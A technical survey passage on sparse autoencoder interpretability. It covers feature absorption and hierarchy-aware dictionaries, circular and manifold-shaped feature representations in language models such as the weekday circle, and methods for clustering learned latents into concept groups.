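Other implications hold in most cases but not all. Most words that end in "-ly" are adverbs, but "friendly" is not. If 5% of a child's occurrences lack the parent, coverage is 0.95 even with perfect latents, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts the pair and a threshold of 0.98 rejects it. Absorption has no such cutoff, since it also occurs when the hierarchy is not strict.

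A child feature may also have two parents. The word "short" starts with S and is an adjective, so its latent can include both directions and belong to both groups. A tree allows each child only one parent, so keeping both links requires a more general graph, in which the "starts with S" and "adjective" groups overlap but neither contains the other.

### Why coverage gives false positives

Cao and colleagues found two kinds of false parent in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. One was a latent active on about 20% of tokens, with no meaning they could identify. Its decoder direction was close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. Many narrow, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it. Density alone would give an unrelated child a coverage of only about 0.2, so the dense latent's activity must also depend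 on something these tokens share, though this is a much weaker connection than a shared concept.

The second false parent, latent 1343 in one dictionary, had a clear meaning. It is active mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". The coverage test assigned it two plausible children, which respond to narrower kinds of time expression, and a third that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is only weakly active on those political words, but the test counts any activation above zero.

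Raising that cutoff would remove the political latent, but it could remove true children too, because a partly absorbed parent is also only weakly active when its child is present.

### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues add a second requirement, that both latents help to reconstruct the child concept. Let $d_c^*$ be the direction of that concept in the model, and let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, all of length 1. The reconstruction score is

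$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big),$$

which is high only if both decoder directions align with the concept. To estimate $d_c^*$, they train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent is active from all other tokens.

The score excludes both false parents. The dense latent aligned poorly with the probes for its ten highest-coverage children, and the time latent aligned much less with the probe for the political latent than with the probes for its real children.

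The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself. For the child latent that responds to "Monday", the time latent had only the third-highest alignment with the probe. The second-highest was a latent for tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", which apparently represents numerical prefixes. Alignment alone would favor the prefix latent as the parent, so coverage is still needed to check whether a parent is general enough.

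The score also depends on how the probe estimates the concept's direction. In the two-feature example, the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Subtracting the average vector without the child from the average vector with it gives $0.79 f_1 + f_2$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the parent. A classifier that maximises the margin between the two classes would use only $f_2$, because the parent does not help separate them, so the true parent would score 0. The method therefore needs a probe that includes the parent's direction in its estimate, which ordinary probe accuracy does not measure.

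### A penalty that follows a tree

Statisticians had studied hierarchical dictionaries before SAEs. In sparse coding, an optimisation procedure finds the activations for each input, where an SAE would use an encoder. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arrange the dictionary's units in a tree and allow a unit to be active only if all its ancestors are active. They encourage this with a penalty on groups, each containing one unit and all its descendants:

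$$\Omega(z) = \sum_g w_g \lVert z_g \rVert,$$

where $z_g$ holds the activations in group $g$ and $w_g$ is a positive weight.

This penalty removes the incentive for absorption in the two-feature example, where the groups are {parent, child} and {child}. The table compares the two codes for an input with both features, using weights of 1 and Euclidean length.

| Penalty | Both latents active | Child latent alone |
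|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Number of groups in use | 2 | 2 |
| Tree penalty $\Omega$ | 2.41 | 2.83 |

Silencing the parent does not reduce the number of active groups, because an active child already makes the parent's group active. The penalty $\Omega$ is larger for the absorbed code, because the child's larger activation counts in both groups.

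Jenatton and colleagues tested the idea by reconstructing small, corrupted patches of natural images with dictionaries learned with and without the tree. The tree helped most on the most corrupted patches, reducing the error from 72.1 to 65.9 at 90% noise, compared with 19.3 to 18.6 at 50%.

They chose the tree before training, and training fitted the units to it, so a good fit does not show that the data had that particular hierarchy. They also warn that requiring activations to be non-negative, as most SAEs do, can produce patterns that violate the tree rule. A child with two parents makes the computation harder, because its groups overlap without nesting. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal et al., 2011) shows that the computation remains efficient if the penalty uses each group's largest activation.

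### Matryoshka SAEs

For a language model, nobody knows the tree in advance. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, impose levels without specifying any links. They order the latents and choose a series of cutoffs $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every cutoff,

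$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. The early latents must reconstruct every input without the later ones, which favours general features.

Suppose the first level of the two-feature SAE contains only the parent latent. Without absorption, that level misses the child feature on 5% of inputs, for an expected error of 0.05. If the parent latent is inactive when the child feature is present, the level misses both features on those inputs, and the expected error doubles to 0.10. With the earlier penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ applied at both levels, absorption would reduce the penalty by less than 0.01, which is not enough to offset the 0.05 increase in error.

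Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five levels on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared these with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. At an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

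The effect also appears in a smaller model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still activated on the name.

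The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. These direct drawbacks were modest. A less visible one is feature hedging, which is worst in small dictionaries such as the first level. With hedging, the parent latent stays active where it should, but its direction includes part of the child's direction.

Since absorption and hedging shift the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving the inner levels less weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced a nearly perfect SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, including feature splitting, and kept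 absorption low. However, no single weight can balance every parent-child pair, because the right balance differs from pair to pair.

### Learning the links

A Matryoshka SAE has levels but doesn't record which latents are children of which others, so researchers have to find the pairs afterwards. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer of the dictionary or no parent. It enforces Jenatton and colleagues' rule with a gate that sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. It also uses a nested loss like that of the Matryoshka SAE.

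The gate makes coverage perfect by construction, so coverage is no evidence that a Tree SAE's links are meaningful. Any shared meaning between parent and child has to come from training with the nested loss. If the child latent alone represents a concept of length 1 and the parent's direction is unrelated, the full reconstruction is perfect and a standard loss is 0. The nested loss is 1, because the parent's level reconstructs none of the concept. Training can reduce that loss by turning the parent towards the concept, but it can also go too far and make the parent represent the child concept directly.

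During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents with a larger accumulated loss, meaning parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly. In one four-layer run, these moves reduced the share of permanently inactive latents in the third layer from 8% to almost zero.

Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 parent latents from the more active half of each dictionary, found candidate children, and trained a probe for each child. A pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five most aligned with the probe. Tree SAEs had a substantially larger share of passing pairs than top-k or Matryoshka SAEs, and their built-in links did slightly better than a coverage search of the same dictionary. Absorption and splitting are a more neutral comparison, because this test measures properties that the Tree SAE's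 training encourages. Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. Some Tree SAE links still fail the reconstruction condition, and Tree SAEs have more inactive latents than the other designs.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane et al., 2025) builds the link between parent and child features into the architecture. Each general latent has its own small autoencoder for more specific features, which is used only when that latent is active. The design is based on evidence that language models represent a category with one direction for the category itself and a small subspace for its possible values.

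### Matching-pursuit SAEs

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace the ordinary encoder, which computes all activations at once, with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in steps. It selects the latent whose decoder direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just selected. This suits a hierarchy in which directions at different levels are orthogonal and those at the same level may overlap, an arrangement Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality.

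One test of the matching-pursuit SAE used 20 synthetic concepts, including 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept the two levels apart but gave siblings directions that partly opposed one another. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations among siblings, as long as the siblings weren't too similar. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents.

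The hierarchical advantage did not carry over to GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the designs they tested but more absorption and splitting than a top-k SAE. This may be because the algorithm first selects the feature that best matches the input. If the dictionary already contains an absorbed child with direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt 2$, an input of $f_1 + f_2$ matches the child with a score of 1.41 and the parent with a score of 1. Selecting the child leaves no residual, so the parent does not activate.

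Toy hierarchies may also be too easy a test. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. About eight features were present at once when none were nested. No SAE recovered all the features, and none merged a parent with its child, although theory predicts such merging. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. The share of features that were nested had almost no effect. Plascencia used a basic SAE with an activation penalty, so newer designs might still succeed, but the result shows that neither clean recovery nor clean absorption is guaranteed in a crowded space.

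### Consistency across inputs

Standard sparsity rules count the latents active on one input at a time, so they do not discourage using one latent for a concept on some inputs and another latent on others. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, add a penalty that compares inputs across a batch:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\big).$$

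Here $n$ is the number of latents, and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over the batch. Latent $j(i)$ is the one whose decoder direction is most similar to latent $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of those two directions, or zero if that is negative.

In a batch of 100 inputs from the two-feature example, the parent occurs alone 20 times and with the child 5 times. Full absorption lowers the summed activation from 30 to about 27 but raises the sum of the two lengths from $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ to $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$, so penalising the lengths reverses the preference for full absorption. However, the sum of the lengths is lowest, at 7.07, when the child latent absorbs one third of the parent's contribution, so the lengths alone would favour partial absorption. The factor $\rho_i^2$ corrects this by making the penalty zero when the two directions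 are at right angles. On real SAEs, Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs were in the range where the lengths alone discourage further absorption.

The SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, an average of 100 active latents, and five seeds per method. C²R and the two alternatives all build on BatchTopK. One alternative, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how active the latents are. The output score is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

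| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |

C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption with no loss in the output score. Matryoshka SAEs remove more but slightly lower the output score. The confidence intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap on absorption, so it is uncertain whether taking activations into account helps. The differences in splitting are also within the uncertainty. On Llama 3 8B, C²R lowered absorption from 0.147 to 0.041, close to Matryoshka's 0.035. On Qwen3 8B, absorption was below 0.01 for every method, so there was little to improve.

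C²R is meant to gather a concept into one latent so that no group is needed, and it does not link latents to each other. Jin and colleagues caution that it may also suppress distinct features with similar directions.

### What a tree adds to a group

A flat group lists the latents for one concept, while a tree also lets a user choose how general the concept should be. In the dictionary trained on children's stories, a user could choose the latent for female words, the one for female names or the one for "Lily". The group is then the chosen latent and all its descendants, the same set that Jenatton and colleagues penalise together.

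The tree also specifies which members should be active together. If the "Lily" latent is active, the latents for female names and female words should be too, but the latent for "Sue" need not be. An active child with an inactive parent suggests absorption, a wrong link or a false activation. Block sparsity, which makes all members of a group active or inactive together, would be a poor rule here because "Lily" and "Sue" are different tokens.

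In a dictionary that follows the tree rule exactly, adding descendants to a group does not improve its recall, because the parent is already active wherever they are. Gating a child latent on its parent can also reduce recall for specific concepts. If the parent latent detects 95% of the child's cases and the child latent is active on 95% of those, the child's recall is only about 90%. Adding descendants helps only where the parent latent fails to activate on some cases of its concept, as happens under absorption.

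Even a correct tree leaves out some of the structure among sibling latents. For example, it can place latents for Monday, Tuesday and Friday under a latent for time, but it doesn't represent that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Friday.

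## Concepts with a continuous range of values

The weekdays form a loop in which Monday is as close to Sunday as to Tuesday, and a tree cannot represent that order. Years, colours and temperatures also have near and distant values. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange some such values in circles. Each SAE latent has only one direction, so an SAE divides a circle among several latents, and a larger dictionary can divide it more finely.

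### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues question the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature has a single direction. They let a feature have several dimensions, then ask whether it is made up of simpler features. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes separates it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. For example, the location of a place might reduce to latitude and longitude, and the breed of a dog to one feature per breed. A feature whose values form a circle can't be reduced in either way. Its two coordinates depend on each other, since a point on the unit circle whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and both are nonzero at almost every point.

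Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing GPT-2's activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups, they found three whose reconstructions formed circles in calendar order, one each for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. The shapes are closer to cones, because the radius varies with how strongly the feature is present. They had expected to find more interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

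They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answers 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answers 29. The researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did, so a two-dimensional subspace holds most of what the model uses in those layers to identify the day.

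### Dividing a circle among latents

Suppose a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. An SAE has $n$ latents for it, only one is active at a time, and each covers an equal arc centred on its decoder direction. For a point at angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average error is

$$E(n) = \frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

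The total variance is 1, so $E(n)$ is the share of variance the latents leave unexplained. The last column of the table gives a different code for the same circle. In this code, the two latents nearest each point are active together and reconstruct it exactly.

| Latents on the circle | Unexplained variance, one latent active | Average summed activation, two latents active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
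| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

Beyond a handful of latents the error is close to $3.3/n^2$, so doubling their number cuts it to about a quarter. It never reaches zero. A discrete feature is different, because one latent can reconstruct it completely and a second adds nothing. With two latents active there is no error left to reduce, but the summed activation still falls as $n$ grows, so a penalty on activations also rewards finer division. (A real SAE can only approximate this second code, because its encoder computes each activation in one simple step.)

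Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from such a circle, with a penalty on activations. The loss kept falling slightly as more latents were added, each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after there were dozens of them.

Splitting a uniform circle into arcs is a kind of feature splitting, but there are no natural boundaries between the arcs. The base64 latent, by contrast, split into letters and digits, which a person can name. Rotating all the decoder directions around the circle by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, which is one reason training runs with different seeds may learn different individual latents.

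### When division uses up latents

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so those that divide a circle are not available for other features. Michaud and colleagues describe training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is present and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces, which rules out absorption.

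If a circle is present on 1% of tokens and already has eight latents, the formula above implies that adding a ninth would lower the error on those tokens by roughly 0.01, or 0.0001 averaged over all tokens. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, that is a larger reduction than from adding a latent for a new discrete feature of the same strength that occurs on fewer than one token in 10,000.

How serious this becomes depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on that feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE uses for it. The number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its total number of latents, $N$, if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta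 = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold (a curve or surface of values) whose loss fell slowly, and every other feature was discrete. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used nearly all its remaining latents on the manifold.

A circle would take up only about 19,000 of the 100 million latents at the simulation's feature frequencies, because its error falls with $\beta = 2$ in the one-latent code. A shape would take up far more only if adding latents kept reducing its error slightly, even when it already had very many. Michaud and colleagues found this slow decline for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, with $\beta$ around 0.05. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents are active, although splitting and absorption distort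 those frequencies.

Michaud and colleagues also found evidence that points the other way. When they varied the feature's strength, using radii between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a fixed threshold cannot pick out the same arc at every radius. A latent that activates only when the input along its direction reaches 0.97 is active within about 15° of that direction at radius 1, within about 61° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, so this may be the more realistic case. But the experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A top-k SAE ranks latents against one another, and when a feature appears on its own, that ranking does not change with radius, so finer division could still reduce the loss.

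Real dictionaries show little sign of dividing a concept among very many latents. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, at most about 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one dictionary they inspected closely, those neighbours were never active. However, a circle needs at least 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours become that similar, so this check would miss moderate division. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds limit SAEs in practice.

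### Capture, shattering and dilution

Two directions are enough to describe a circle, however many latents an SAE spends on it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn this into a standard that an SAE can meet or miss. Let $\mathcal M$ be the manifold of a concept's values and $k$ the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it, after subtracting a constant offset. A circle has $k = 2$, although one number, the angle, locates a point on it. The SAE captures $\mathcal M$ with precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

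$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(h)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal M.$$

The same few latents must therefore reconstruct every value of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues call the alternative "tiling", where different latents cover different parts of the manifold, and divide it into two regimes.

| Regime | Size of the group | Latents active at one point |
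|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | The whole group |
| Shattering | Much larger than $k$ | One or very few, each with its own region |
| Dilution | Much larger than $k$ | Several redundant ones, in sets that overlap from point to point |

The circle with 24 latents and one active at a time is an example of shattering. If six of the 24 were active at every point, and the six changed gradually around the circle, the circle would be an example of dilution. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the activations accurately in either case, so low reconstruction error is not evidence of capture.

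Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if some $k$ decoder directions span the subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, and dictionaries with many similar latents will exceed it. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an ideal search for the best sparse code.

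The definition is slightly too strict for ordinary SAEs, whose activations cannot be negative. Two latents can reach only one side of a circle centred on the offset, and covering the whole circle takes at least three. In general, $k+1$ well-placed latents are enough, as are $2k$ latents in opposite pairs. Needing up to $2k$ latents is therefore not a meaningful failure of the SAE.

To see when each regime appears, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from 48 known manifolds, with six variants each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each manifold occupies its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each data point is the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents on this data, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the few decoder directions that best explained it,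 kept only those latents' activations, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the SAE still reconstructed.

Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared the same latents, and with more, several redundant latents were active at each point (dilution). The sparsity setting can therefore determine whether a concept has a compact group at all. However, the benchmark has more room for its concepts than a language model does. Its 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, counting one for a line segment, and 128 are available, so they could all fit without superposition.

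### Five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations for nine concepts, mostly by filling a template with many values, such as about 900 colour codes, 199 years or 150 temperatures. Principal component analysis gave a circle for days, a helix for years, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue running around it. They trained standard, JumpReLU, top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents on 500 million tokens.

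None of the designs gave compact capture. The average reconstruction across concepts and SAEs kept improving as the researchers added latents to the group, and levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping ranges of values, which is why Bhalla and colleagues place current SAEs in the dilution regime. The average does not show whether some concepts come much closer to capture than others.

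Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of a year, which are active once every ten years, and others for the decade, so the latents do more than divide a curve into periods. If each digit and each decade had one latent, about 30 latents could identify 199 years. Such a code treats a year as a pair of categories, and a latent for years ending in 7 is active at many separate points on the helix. This code also raises doubt about what the helix represents, because the templates for years, ages and temperatures all contain numerals, and part of the geometry may belong to numbers in general.

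### Are geometric objects the proper unit?

Bhalla and colleagues conclude from these results that interpretability should treat geometric objects, not only single directions, as its basic units. A latent that covers one stretch of a curve is meaningful only as part of the whole curve, and pushing the activation along that latent's direction alone can move it off the curve. They try to recover the groups after training by looking at which latents are active together or exclude one another, but they call this a workaround until someone trains dictionaries with geometric units.

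The best case for their view comes from how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. To predict where a line breaks in fixed-width text, the model must track how many characters the line already has. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and that six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. Ten latents cover the curve, usually with two active at a time. Replacing the activation within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line. The curve also made the next step easier to understand. Attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) rotate the curve for the current count to align it with the curve for the line width. Described in latents, the same operation is many separate interactions, a burden that Gurnee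 and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

Even here, the geometric description did not replace the latents, since Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by starting from latents that responded to ranges of character counts. They add that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply when nobody can list a concept's values in advance.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each possible answer. They then intervened on the model by moving its activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas along a straight line it jumped between days that are not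 neighbours. Distances along the curve also matched differences between the model's output distributions, with a correlation of 0.999 for ages, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

A fitted curve can still imply more structure than the model represents. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday intervention at layer 2, before most of the model's computation. The output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where a smooth change in the activation translates more directly into a smooth change in probabilities.

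Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the spaces between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. This shift is real, but it is at most about 6° when neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produce shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. After the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all the days alike, the activations from 32,799 excerpts of web text formed seven clusters.

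If this is right, the weekday circle is a poor example of endless division. Seven latents, one per day, could reconstruct the seven points exactly with one active at a time, and an eighth would not improve the reconstruction. The apparent shattering would then be a correct description of seven values. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, and they have not tested continuous concepts such as colour.

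A circular arrangement also does not show that the model calculates by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they transferred the internal result of $6 + 8$ from an addition prompt into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February. At the last token, where the model gives its answer, the answer is present by layer 18, but the circle of months becomes reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25. These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day that the model read as input, because the circle can store that input even if the model does the sum elsewhere.

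Together, these experiments support the claim that a subspace is often a better unit than a latent for reading or changing an ordered value, which is narrower than the claim Bhalla and colleagues make. Researchers who fit a curve inside that subspace need to test separately for each concept whether the model uses everything on the curve.

### Continuous values, categories and binary properties

A subspace can represent many values in few dimensions. The character count has 150 values in six dimensions, and a circle has any number of values in two. A category such as "animals" lacks this advantage if its members have no order. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent "is an animal" as one vector and a set of simple alternatives, such as kinds of animal, as the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three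 alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on). A simplex with $m$ corners has $m - 1$ dimensions, so 100 breeds of dog would need 99. A subspace that large is hardly simpler than a list of 100 latents, and the latents in the list also have names. Such a feature is reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues.

Park and colleagues checked their account on 957 concepts in the Gemma language model, but the geometric evidence is weaker than the number of concepts suggests. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same shapes and right angles appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Simplices may also form because the model has to choose an output. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites earlier work in which classes converge to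 the corners of a simplex in a classifier's final layer. The case for describing a category as a parent latent with a list or tree of children therefore rests mainly on convenience and on how the latents behave.

A binary property such as "starts with S" is most naturally described by a single direction. Because of absorption, a group for this property may have to include the latent for "short". The subspace the group spans is then too broad to represent the concept well, because it contains everything the latent adds for the word "short", most of which has nothing to do with the letter. The group is still useful for its combined activity.

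A continuous concept can also be present or absent, as when a text does or doesn't mention a weekday. If the weekdays lay on a circle centred on zero, no single direction could detect whether one was mentioned, because Monday and the opposite side of the circle would give readings of opposite sign. Engels and colleagues found a cone, which avoids this problem. Position along its axis indicates how strongly any weekday is present, and the angle around the axis indicates which one. With a group of weekday latents, checking whether any latent is active is enough to detect a weekday, but telling Monday from Tuesday requires knowing which latents are active and how strongly.

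## Forming groups from a trained dictionary

A trained dictionary has no record of which latents belong together, so anyone who wants a group of weekday latents has to find them among tens of thousands of others. Some methods start from a concept and search for latents that fit it. Others cluster the whole dictionary, and people work out afterwards what each cluster represents. A group also needs a readout, a rule that turns its members' activations into one score for the concept.

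### Similar decoder directions

The simplest way to cluster latents is by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which requires no text or labels. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this method to a dictionary for the language model Mistral 7B. It links every pair of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Each connected component, a set of latents linked directly or through other latents, is then treated as a cluster.

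For clusters of more than three latents, the paper counts the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among the decoder directions. The median Mistral cluster has 1.67 latents per component, and the figure is 2.18 for a GPT-2 dictionary clustered by another method. The paper takes this as a sign that several latents share a smaller space. The Mistral figure is weak evidence, however. Explaining 80% of the variance takes only about 80% of the dimensions when latents are at right angles to one another, so even those would score between 1.25 and 1.5.

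Clustering by direction assumes that latents for one concept point in similar directions. This assumption can fail when the concept's values lie on a circle. Four latents spaced evenly around a circle have cosines of 0 or −1 with one another, so no positive threshold links them. Seven evenly spaced latents form one component at any threshold below 0.62, the cosine between neighbours. Absorption also violates the assumption. The latent for "short" carries the first-letter information for that word, but its cosine with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12.

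*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for shared subspaces instead. Its algorithm, k-subspace clustering, divides the decoder directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. It could group the four latents on the circle, since they lie in one plane. But the user must choose the number of groups in advance, and the paper uses both 512 and 768. Any two directions lie in some plane, so a group is evidence of shared structure only if it has more latents than dimensions.

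### Co-activation and its thresholds

Another approach groups latents that are active at the same time. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tried this on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image, its recent motion and the intended route. Their SAE has 384 latents, of which they kept the 258 that were active on between 0.5% and 50% of 106,360 driving scenes. For each pair they computed the correlation between the two on-off patterns,

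$$\rho_{ab} = \frac{p_{ab} - p_a p_b}{\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_b(1-p_b)}},$$

where $p_a$ is the share of scenes on which latent $a$ is active and $p_{ab}$ the share on which both are. They linked pairs at or above a threshold and kept connected components of at least three latents.

| Correlation threshold | Number of clusters | Latents in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
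| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

At 0.35, the four clusters correspond to slow straight driving, left turns, fast straight driving and right turns. The researchers assigned each scene to the cluster with the highest average activation, then matched each cluster to its most common route. This identified the route (straight, left or right) in 98.3% of scenes, although the clustering used no labels. The route is one of the model's inputs, so it is easier to recover than most concepts.

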